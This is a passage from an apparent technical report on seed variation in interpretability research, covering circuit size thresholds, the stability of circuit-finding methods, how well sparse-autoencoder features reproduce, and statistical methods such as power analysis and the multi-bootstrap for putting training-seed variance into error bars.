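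The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed only in which name was repeated. While the model processed one sentence, they replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the outputs from the other sentence. The replacement succeeded if the model then switched to the other sentence's answer. Writing μ(S) for the success rate of a set of heads S, they defined the size of the circuit as

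M = the number of heads in the smallest set with μ(S) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses.

| Run | Success rate of the best pair | Success rate of the best three | Heads needed at τ = 0.90 | Heads needed at τ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 21 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
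| Seed 777 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

With a threshold of 0.90, the circuit has two heads in every run, so a paper could report that its size is stable, but with a threshold of 0.95 the same data support the claim that circuit size depends on the seed. The success rates vary smoothly, but M is a whole number, so it jumps from 2 to 3 when the best pair falls below the threshold. At 0.95, seeds 777 and 49 differ by one head because their best pairs scored 0.956 and 0.907.

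Circuit size can also jump within one run. He and colleagues tracked one of the models over the second half of its training. Its circuit size at the 0.95 threshold went from two to three and back to two, while the model's accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

The choice of test sentences matters most when a score is close to the threshold. The best pair of heads in seed 343 succeeded on 90.5% of 2,048 sentence pairs, with a standard error of about 0.65 percentage points, so another set of sentences could easily put the result below 90% and raise the circuit size to three. He and colleagues calculated how many individual replacements it would take to confirm, with at most a 5% risk of error, that two heads are enough at the 0.90 threshold. It would typically take 391 for seed 81 and 72,728 for seed 343. The number grows with the inverse square of the score's distance from the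 threshold, so halving the distance roughly quadruples the replacements required.

Choosing the best of many candidate sets adds a further error, because the chosen set often just happened to do well on the sentences used. He et al. set thresholds half a percentage point above the true score of the best set, so that any claim to have found a sufficient circuit would be false. Taking the scores on 100 prompts at face value led to this false claim 38% of the time, and using 2,000 prompts still led to it 16% of the time. Reporting the best success rate for each number of heads, as in the table, avoids much of the problem because readers can see how close each result is to the threshold.

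The best pair of heads was in a similar place in all five runs, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small, which has the same architecture but a different training recipe, needs three heads at the 0.90 threshold, and its best pair succeeds only 46.6% of the time. That is far outside the range of the five seeds, so the recipe probably matters, but one run of OpenAI's recipe isn't enough to show what is typical of that recipe.

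He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones in a string of binary digits was odd or even. Each had six hidden units, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. At the 0.90 threshold, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The researchers tested every possible set of units on every possible combination of inputs, so the differences can't come from the search or the choice of test examples. The counts still depend on the threshold, but networks with perfect accuracy can differ in how many units carry the answer.

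The same method found circuits of different sizes in three Qwen2.5 models that could all recall the capitals of countries almost perfectly. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed three. With only one training run at each size, we can't tell whether the difference comes from model size or the seed.

### Different circuits from the same model

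Circuits can also differ because of the method that finds them. Most automatic methods estimate how much each connection between components affects the output, average these estimates over a set of prompts and keep the connections with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this procedure on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters each, keeping every model's weights fixed.

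They compared circuits by the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one circuit

Méloux and colleagues first drew 100 new prompt sets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and found a circuit for each. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, which means that two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was higher when they generated fresh prompts of the same type (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80). They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under random redrawing is at least 0.8, a threshold the average circuit in their experiments would fail.

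Changing the settings of the method had a larger effect. In one case, the overlap between a circuit and the most typical one for that model and task was only 0.07. The two circuits had nine and six connections and shared only one. With circuits this small, adding or removing a single connection changes the overlap a great deal. But larger circuits also had low overlap. On another task, circuits of 10 and 28 connections had an overlap of 0.09.

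Part of this instability comes from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, a connection's effect still varied between prompts by about half its average size. The faster estimates that most researchers use varied by more than their average size. The selection step then either keeps or drops each connection, so a small change in its score can add it to the circuit or remove it. Similarly, a threshold can change the number of heads in He and colleagues' work.

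As with probes, researchers comparing circuits across training seeds need to repeat the method within each run to see how much of the spread comes from the method. For circuits, this means redrawing the prompts. The Jaccard index can't compare circuits between runs directly, because the numbering of heads differs from run to run. They would have to match the heads first, or compare something that doesn't depend on their numbers, such as circuit size or relative depth.

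One way to reduce the variation from the method is to keep only the parts that it finds repeatedly. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run a circuit-finding method on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keep a component only if it appears in enough of the results, usually 95% for image networks. This guarantees mathematically, with 99.9% confidence, that the component would stay in the circuit if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. With the usual settings for image networks, the limit is one example. The resulting circuits were also smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. For a standard image network, they were about half the size and reached 95% accuracy instead of 83%.

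Anani and colleagues also report that their circuits "converge across random seeds", and they present this as evidence that their procedure is reliable. These are analysis seeds in this report's terms, because they tested networks that others had already trained, including GPT-2 small. A GPT-2 trained from a new seed could have a different circuit, and the procedure could certify that circuit just as firmly.

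## Measuring how much of a sparse-autoencoder dictionary is stable

Like the circuit-finding methods above, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can produce different results for the same model. The experiments below keep the language model fixed and change only the analysis seed, so any disagreement between the dictionaries comes from the SAEs. If two dictionaries for the same model share 42% of their features, then a 42% overlap between dictionaries for two different models is not evidence that the models differ.

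### Matching the features of two dictionaries

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a representation h into a longer list z of feature activations, most of them zero. The decoder then uses z to build an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the vectors b are the SAE's weights, and σ is the step that leaves most of z at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. If feature 12 has an activation of 3, feature 700 has an activation of 1 and all the others are at zero, then ĥ is three times direction 12 plus direction 700, plus the fixed offset b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

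loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty for using many features)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. In a *ReLU* SAE, σ replaces negative values with zero, and the penalty (usually the sum of the feature activations) pushes most of the rest to zero. A *TopK* SAE keeps only the k largest values for each token, so it doesn't need the penalty.

The order of the features is arbitrary, as it is for neurons, so researchers have to match them before comparing two dictionaries:

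1. Take the decoder direction of every feature in both dictionaries.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity of every pair, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
3. Pair the features. In one-to-one matching, the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. In nearest-neighbour matching, each feature simply takes its most similar counterpart, so two features may share a partner.
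4. Count a pair as a match if its similarity is at least 0.7.

The pairing rule makes little difference to which features are matched. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules on the same dictionaries, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%.

The threshold matters more. A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance, but it still allows an angle of about 46 degrees between two "matching" features, so they can differ considerably. As with universal neurons, fewer features count as stable when the threshold is higher. Gerasimov and colleagues found this in every type of SAE they tested, although the ranking of the types stayed the same.

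Cosine similarity can also be misleading when all the activations share a large offset from zero, because directions that include this offset look similar to each other. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) grouped the activations of a Pythia model into clusters and compared the cluster centres. Their average cosine similarity was 0.36 before subtracting the mean activation and 0.002 after. Subtracting the mean first is especially important for SAEs that build their directions from such centres.

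### How many features two dictionaries share

Paulo and Belrose fitted two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, to a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. They used a stricter definition of a match than the one above. Two features had to be paired both when matching by decoder directions and when matching by encoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features matched. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% did. The Llama dictionaries were also wider, so this drop doesn't show that larger language models have less stable features.

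Paulo and Belrose then fitted seven more SAEs to the Pythia layer. On average, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match each time, only about 1% would have no match in any of the eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). Some features must therefore recur much more reliably than others, and a single overlap figure doesn't show this variation.

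A clear interpretation doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur. One feature in the first dictionary responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. That description, written by a language model, scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where the feature would activate, compared with an average of 0.72. But the feature's partner in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. On average, though, features found in more dictionaries had better explanations.

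How often a feature activates also partly predicts whether it is stable. The features that activated most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries, and the rarest in only one. But many features without a match activated more often than features that all nine dictionaries shared.

Some earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary ReLU SAEs fitted to GPT-2 from two seeds learned similar features. SAEs trained to preserve the model's final predictions, instead of the activations at one layer, learned quite different features from different seeds. Many dictionaries can apparently lead to the same predictions. When the SAEs were also trained to preserve the activations in later layers, their features were again similar across seeds.

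### Estimating a reappearance rate for each feature

With two dictionaries, each feature either has a match or doesn't. Gerasimov and colleagues fitted 96 TopK SAEs to the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and k = 64, so that they could estimate how often each feature recurs. They chose one dictionary as the reference and calculated

reappearance rate of feature i = (number of other dictionaries with a match for i) / 95

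They call a feature *stable* if its rate is at least 95% and *unstable* if its rate is at most 5%. Of the features, 52% were stable, 10% were unstable, and 38% were in between. In another of their comparisons, with the same layer and dictionary size, 45% were stable and 8% were unstable, so a difference of a few points between two settings may not mean much.

On average, two of these dictionaries shared about 75% of their features, much more than the 42% for Pythia. However, Gerasimov and colleagues used smaller dictionaries, studied a different part of a different model and compared only decoder directions.

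Few teams will train 96 dictionaries, and using only a handful can be misleading about how stable an individual feature is. The table shows how often a feature would reappear in all of a few additional dictionaries, given its true rate of reappearance.

| True reappearance rate | In both of 2 | In all of 5 | In all of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 3% | less than 0.001% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 1% |
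| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 36% |

A feature that recurs 50% of the time has a 25% chance of appearing in both of two further dictionaries and so looking perfectly stable. With five further dictionaries, that chance falls to 3%, but a feature that recurs 80% of the time still has a 33% chance of appearing in all five. To show with 95% confidence that a particular feature recurs at least 95% of the time, a researcher would need to find it in every one of 59 further dictionaries.

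A small study can still estimate the average rate at which features appear, because that doesn't require sorting them into stable and unstable. It shouldn't report the share of features that appeared every time as the share that are stable, because that figure will include many features of intermediate stability and will fall as more dictionaries are added.

### What the unstable features do

The unstable features in GPT-2 mattered less than the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much less of the variation in the activations it explained. They also replaced GPT-2's activations with the damaged reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Stable features were active on about 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, so the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable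 one. Removing the stable features still worsened both measures far more.

Four unstable features are together active more often than one stable feature, so the rarity of unstable features can't explain the result. But stable features also reach higher activations, and the test didn't correct for that. The test also measured the effect of random groups of features, so a particular unstable feature could still be important for a particular behaviour.

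Unstable features often respond to spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often respond to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features with good automatic explanations, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. When GPT-5 judged whether a feature was stable from its explanation alone, it was right in 88 of 100 cases, compared with about 50 for guessing.

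Gerasimov and colleagues also fitted SAEs to a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but many features still had explanations with high scores. Refitting the SAE from new seeds therefore revealed a problem that was not visible in the explanation scores.

### Type of SAE, sparsity and width

The share of stable features depends heavily on the kind of SAE. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in each dictionary. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and set activations below it to zero.

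| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At a similar number of active features, the ReLU dictionary is much more stable than the TopK one, but it leaves 16.7% of the variance unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. However, the JumpReLU dictionary with 93 active features explains as much variance as the TopK dictionary with 80, and it has about a third as many unstable features.

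Allowing more active features made TopK dictionaries less stable. Paulo and Belrose found the same effect in Pythia and also found more overlap in ReLU dictionaries than in TopK ones.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about the two types. TopK dictionaries were more consistent in their experiments, with an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features on language-model activations. Brzozowski and Chung note this conflict, which remains unresolved, and say one possible reason is that the studies had different numbers of "dead" features, which never activate.

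The average similarity of 0.80 also isn't comparable with the 42% from Paulo and Belrose. Suppose 80% of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.20. The average would be 0.80, and 80% of the features would pass the 0.7 threshold. If every pair had a similarity of 0.80, the average would be the same but all the features would pass.

Wider dictionaries usually share a smaller fraction of their features across seeds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) refitted SAEs of three widths with one new seed each.

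| Features in the dictionary | Features active per text (k) | Features with a match | Share with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

Peng and colleagues measured these figures on the output of gemini-embedding-2, a Google model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers for tasks such as search. The figures don't describe the inner layers of a chatbot. Width may also not be the only reason for the drop to 54.5%. The largest dictionary had twice as many active features, which tends to reduce overlap. All three SAEs were trained for the same number of steps, so a typical feature in the largest one had fewer examples to learn from, and Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases overlap.

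Although the share fell, the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856. Peng and colleagues propose that a small dictionary recovers the features most common in the data, and that a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones. In line with this, 72.6% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in each of five larger dictionaries. The low share of matched features in a wide dictionary therefore doesn't mean that the common features have become unreliable.

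Width had less regular effects in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments. Increasing it from 16,384 to 65,536 features lowered the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A figure measured at one layer or in one model may therefore not apply to a dictionary trained on another.

When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text for their main SAE from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

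### Different directions in the same subspace

A feature can fail to reappear even when the new dictionary covers the same part of the representation. Suppose one dictionary has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has three features that are also at right angles to one another, (0.67, −0.33, 0.67), (0.67, 0.67, −0.33) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67). Every point in the space can be written as a weighted sum of the features in either set, so the two sets span the same *subspace*. But the highest similarity between features from different sets is 0.67, so none of them match at a threshold of 0.7.

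When two sets of features can reconstruct the same inputs, an SAE usually learns the set that needs fewer active features. If most inputs lie along the directions in one set, that set needs one feature for each input and the other needs several. But if the inputs are spread evenly across all directions, neither set has an advantage, and the seed may determine which one the SAE learns.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2. They put the directions of the unstable features from one dictionary, a, into a matrix and found the r directions that best summarise them. They then measured how much of the unstable features in another dictionary, s, lies in the space spanned by those r directions:

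overlap = ‖P_a X_s‖² / ‖X_s‖²

X_s holds the unstable directions from dictionary s as columns, and P_a projects them onto the subspace from dictionary a. With r = 3, the overlap in the example above is 1, although no single feature matches. In GPT-2, the subspace from one dictionary fitted another dictionary's unstable features nearly as well as those of the dictionary it came from.

However, this subspace is large. The unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, as measured by effective rank, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable features. A random subspace of r dimensions would capture r/768 of the total, so a high overlap is impressive only if it is well above r/768.

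To test whether this mechanism could make features unstable, the researchers built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time. The learned features matching the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, although the subspace they spanned was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

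The experiment shows that features which share a small subspace can be hard to recover individually. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish this as the reason features in GPT-2 are unstable. The artificial plane occupies two of 32 dimensions, while the unstable features in GPT-2 occupy more than half the space.

Choosing different directions within the plane can't fully explain the artificial result either. If 20 learned features were spread around a plane, almost any direction in it would be within 45 degrees of one of them and would match at the 0.7 threshold. The match rate of 0.25 suggests that many learned features also pointed partly out of the plane, perhaps because the SAEs had mixed them with other features.

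A theorem that Song and colleagues adapted helps explain why the first 80 features were easier. Under this theorem, a dictionary is unique, apart from the order and scale of its features, if every data point uses at most k features, the SAE reconstructs the data perfectly, the data include enough different combinations of features, and no two combinations of k features produce the same point. The 20 features in the plane violate the last condition, because any three directions in a plane can be combined in more than one way to reach the same point. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a unique dictionary for a language model.

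### Dictionaries that start from the same seed

Two dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same random directions, as may have happened with the SAEs that McCann fitted to separate Pythia runs. For example, a feature that never activates in either SAE may get no training signal, so both copies would keep their initial direction and match perfectly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same random seed. Another group had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that its success depended on the shared seed.

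Brzozowski and Chung found a clearer case in *archetypal SAEs*, which other researchers had proposed as a more stable alternative. An archetypal SAE builds each of its directions as a weighted average of typical activations, usually cluster centres. In the original comparison, every archetypal SAE started with the same cluster centres as its directions, while the ordinary SAEs started from different random directions.

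Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on Pythia-160M to separate the effect of anchoring from the effect of the shared start. They measured the distance between paired SAEs as one minus the average similarity of their matched features, so a lower distance means closer agreement.

| SAE | Starting directions in the pair | Distance after training | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | Different | 0.200 | 93.7% |
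| Archetypal | Same | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Ordinary TopK | Same | 0.112 | 91.4% |

An ordinary SAE with the same starting directions was more stable than the archetypal one and explained more of the variance. When Brzozowski and Chung gave two archetypal SAEs different starting directions, their dictionaries moved closer together during training, but only about half as fast as those of ordinary SAEs. They tested one layer of one language model and one small set of images, so anchoring might still help in other settings.

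One recommendation is to plot the distance between two dictionaries throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, training on the data has made the dictionaries more similar. If it starts at zero, their agreement at the end is no evidence that a new seed would give the same features.

Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues all changed the initial weights but used the same text in the same order. Dictionaries trained on different text might agree less. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on different collections of text, and any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their features.

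### When a statistic counts features

The percentage of a dictionary's features that concern a topic depends on how the SAE happened to divide that topic, which is a problem for researchers, who often want to use a dictionary to describe a model as a whole. One dictionary might have ten narrow features for legal text, while another fitted to the same model covers the same text with four broader ones. So if 3% of one model's features concern law and 2% of another's do, the first model doesn't necessarily represent law in more detail. Counts of spelling features are especially risky to rely on, since unstable features often respond to spelling.

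The most direct check is to fit several SAEs to each model from different analysis seeds, label the features in the same way each time, and recalculate the percentage. If five dictionaries for one model give between 2.1% and 3.4%, a single figure of 2.4% for another model is no evidence that the two models differ.

A statistic may be stable even if the features aren't. In *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of small networks that solve physics equations, matched features from three SAEs fitted to the same network had an average similarity of only about 0.35. But a statistic describing how localised the networks' causal effects are was stable across training seeds. Low overlap between dictionaries is therefore a reason to repeat the calculation, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong.

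Another option is to *weight features by use*:

usage share = (summed activation frequency of the topic's features) / (summed activation frequency of all features)

If the ten narrow features are each active on 0.1% of tokens and the four broad ones on 0.25%, both sets add up to 1%. If total activity is also the same in both dictionaries, the usage share is the same, even though one dictionary has two and a half times as many legal features. Weighting also reduces the influence of unstable features, which in GPT-2 are active less than half as often as stable ones. But if one dictionary uses two features for the same legal words, those words still count twice. The team can avoid this by reporting the share of tokens on which at least one legal feature is active.

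If the question is where the model represents a topic, the team can measure the subspace instead. It can collect the legal features from each dictionary, calculate their overlap as Gerasimov and colleagues did, and compare it with the overlap between equally large sets of features chosen at random. If the legal sets overlap much more than the random ones, the dictionaries place the topic in a similar subspace, even if they divide it differently. This supports a claim about the subspace, but not about any single feature in it.

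### Making dictionaries more stable

Pooling several dictionaries is the most promising remedy so far for unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the features from independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance rates. They then trained the new dictionary briefly on about 2 million tokens. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary, explained nearly as much variance, and did about as well on standard SAE benchmarks. A modest number of source dictionaries was enough to achieve this.

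The extra training made some features reappear less often, which suggests that less stable directions can still help with reconstruction. Pooling also takes several times as much compute as fitting one SAE, and it tends to keep features that recur, so it may discard a rare feature that someone needs. A team that relies on a pooled dictionary should build a second one from new seeds and compare the two.

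Another approach changes the SAE itself, which takes less compute because it needs no extra SAEs. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. In an ordinary SAE the two can be almost unrelated. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires their dot product to equal 1 for every feature. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features, dictionaries trained from different seeds were more similar to each other throughout training than those of ordinary SAEs. The change also improved reconstruction in most tests and left almost no dead features, although the researchers tested it on only two language models.

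## Putting seed variation into error bars and tests

Once a team has retrained its models or refitted its tools, it has several numbers for each condition and has to decide whether the conditions really differ. The standard error has to include every source of variation that could have produced the gap, so an error bar that covers only the choice of test inputs isn't enough.

### Splitting a score into its parts

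Suppose y is 1 if a probe classifies a sentence correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A simple additive model treats y as a sum:

y = μ + condition + seed + input + (seed × input)

Here μ is the overall average accuracy. The condition effect is the difference the dataset makes, which the team with models A and B wants to know. The seed effect is how much better or worse one run is than the average run on its dataset. The input effect is how much easier or harder a sentence is than average across all runs, and the interaction is how much easier or harder still it is for a particular run. The last three effects are random, with variances σ²_seed, σ²_input and σ²_inter.

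If a condition has S runs, all tested on the same n inputs, the variance of its average score is

σ²_seed/S + σ²_input/n + σ²_inter/(S × n)

The standard error is the square root of this. More test sentences reduce the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged. When both conditions use the same inputs, the input effects cancel, which leaves

standard error of the gap = √(2 × [σ²_seed/S + σ²_inter/(S × n)])

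If dataset A helps with some sentences more than others, the gap also depends on which sentences are in the test. The model leaves out this source of variation, which only more test sentences can reduce.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, used a model of this kind to compare two game-playing agents, one with memory and one without. Both trained from the same 30 seeds and played the same 64 maps of a small grid world. The agents choose their moves partly at random, so each trained agent played every map three more times to measure that noise separately. When each agent played each map only once, this noise accounted for 25% of the variation between seeds in the gap between the two agents. The rest came from differences between training runs.

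### The probe example with error bars

Model A's probe scored 0.81 on 10,000 sentences, and model B's scored 0.77. If we count only the variation from the choice of sentences, model A's score has a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19 / 10,000), or about 0.004, and model B's is nearly the same. The gap of 0.04 then has a standard error of √(0.004² + 0.004²) = 0.0057, so the gap appears to be about seven standard errors. Researchers usually call a gap of more than about two standard errors significant.

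The reruns of A ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, which is about the range to expect from five runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. If B varies as much, the standard error of the gap with one run per dataset is

√(2 × [0.03² + 0.004²]) = 0.043

The gap is now slightly less than one standard error. An unlimited supply of test sentences would only reduce 0.043 to 0.042.

With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 0.019. If the average gap is still 0.04, it is now 2.1 standard errors, just short of the critical value of 2.31. That critical value comes from the t-distribution for two groups of five runs, which allows for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from the same ten runs. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.004 to 0.084.

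The table uses assumed values of 0.04 for the true gap and 0.03 for the standard deviation between seeds. *Power* is the chance that the test gives a significant result for this gap.

| Runs per dataset | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Critical value | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.9 | None, as the spread is unknown | – |
| 3 | 0.025 | 1.6 | 2.78 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.019 | 2.1 | 2.31 | 45% |
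| 10 | 0.014 | 3.0 | 2.10 | 80% |
| 20 | 0.010 | 4.2 | 2.02 | 98% |

With five runs per dataset, the team would be more likely to miss a real gap of this size than to detect it. A non-significant result would therefore be poor evidence that the datasets are equally good. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which here takes about ten runs per dataset.

These calculations assume that the whole 0.004 shrinks with more runs and that none of it cancels. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the seed term is so much larger that this hardly matters. An error in the estimate of the seed term matters far more. If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.03 measured from five runs has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.018 to 0.086. If the true standard deviation were 0.045, the team would need about 21 runs per dataset instead of ten.

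### How many runs to train

A rough formula for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is

number of runs ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the gap the team wants to be able to detect and V is the variance of the gap with one run per condition. In the probe example, V is 0.043² and δ is 0.04, which gives nine runs per dataset. Allowing for the t-distribution raises this to ten. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

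Reveron-Fonseca applied the formula to the game-playing agents. Detecting a 20-point difference in final success would take 3 seeds for each type of agent, while a 10-point difference would take 11 and a 5-point difference would take 43. Playing every map three times instead of once would only reduce the 43 seeds to 36, because most of the variation came from training.

The results were very different for a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent had "acquired" the task by passing a success threshold. Replaying the same saved agents changed the verdict for 8 of 30. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquired the task would take 93 seeds, or 46 if each were evaluated three times. This is a good reason to report a probe's accuracy instead of whether it passed 80%.

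A fixed rule about the number of seeds can't suit both measures. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends at least ten seeds as a practical minimum and calls 30 comfortable. Ten happens to suit the probe example, but it would be more than necessary for a gap of 0.15 and far too few for a gap of 0.01. It is better to train a few runs first, estimate the variances, and then choose the number of runs, inputs and repeated measurements.

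### Resampling runs and inputs together

The formulas above work well for averages, but many representation statistics are correlations, ratios or something more complicated. For these, Sellam and colleagues proposed the *multi-bootstrap* along with their 25 BERT runs. A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary with new data by repeatedly drawing from the data already collected. The multi-bootstrap draws from the runs as well as the test inputs:

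1. Put the results in a table with one row per test input and one column per training run.
2. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear several times and others not at all.
3. Draw rows in the same way.
4. Calculate the statistic for each drawn run on the drawn inputs, then average over the runs.
5. Repeat steps 2–4 many times, such as 1,000. The middle 95% of the averages gives a 95% confidence interval.

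If each run has several probes or several rounds of fine-tuning, the researchers average over these within the run and still draw whole runs.

To compare two conditions, the bootstrap calculates the difference between them in every repeat. In a *paired* design, each model in one condition has a partner in the other that came from the same pre-trained run. The bootstrap then uses the same drawn runs and inputs for both conditions, so whatever the partners have in common cancels out. In an *unpaired* design, it uses the same inputs but draws the runs separately for each condition. The p-value is the share of repeats in which the difference goes against the expected direction, which makes the test one-sided.

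Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in systems that work out whom a pronoun refers to. They measured how strongly each system's handling of pronouns for 60 occupations correlated with the share of women and men in those jobs. Across the 25 BERT runs, the correlation varied from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each run a little further on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped, and the correlations fell to between 0.0 and 0.4. The ranges overlap, so someone comparing one model without the extra training to one with it, from a different seed, might have concluded that the extra training increased bias. The paired multi-bootstrap gave an average reduction of 0.162, from 0.423 to 0.261, with a p-value of 0.001.

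They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text. These had no counterparts among the earlier models, so the comparison was unpaired. The average correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that had received only the extra training. Whether this difference looks like an improvement depends on what the bootstrap resamples.

| What the bootstrap redraws | p-value |
|---|---|
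| Runs only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

An analysis that accounted only for seeds would have found a clear benefit from training on swapped text throughout. With only 60 occupations, a different list could easily have changed the result.

The pronoun systems had their own random seeds, so Sellam and colleagues trained five on each of the 25 BERT runs. The averages for the runs had a standard deviation of 0.11. When the researchers instead averaged random groups of five systems regardless of run, the standard deviation was only 0.05. Most of the variation therefore came from BERT's pre-training.

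The multi-bootstrap is less reliable with few runs. The proof that it works assumes many runs and many inputs. When seeds are the main source of variation and there are only five runs, its interval is typically about 37% narrower than one based on the t-distribution. With 25 runs, the difference is about 7%. Another example from Sellam and colleagues compares BERT after one million and two million training steps, using five paired runs. Accuracy on MNLI rose from 83.7% to 84.4%, and they reported a p-value below 0.001. Five pairs can't support such a small p-value without further assumptions, as explained below.

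### A result that disappeared

In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on records from sensors in people's homes. They measured how much a network's representation of recent behaviour improved predictions of what a household would do next, compared with predictions from its usual habits alone. In one comparison, they tested whether training on longer records changed this measure when the training pairs of observations stayed equally close in time.

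The average change across five seeds was +0.0037. Averaging the seeds first and resampling only the households gave a 95% interval of +0.0004 to +0.0075, which excludes zero. Resampling the seeds too widened the interval to −0.0031 to +0.0128, which includes zero, so the researchers reported no effect.

Results in this study varied more between participants than between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.009–0.032 and 0.006–0.008 respectively. Mahmood and colleagues estimate that leaving out the seeds makes their intervals about a fifth too narrow, but in this comparison including them more than doubled the interval's width. Their larger effects, such as two declines of 0.0211 and 0.0170, still had intervals well below zero.

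The sign of the small effect also depended on which data were used to tune the predictor. The effect was significantly positive for some choices and significantly negative for others.

### Counting independent results

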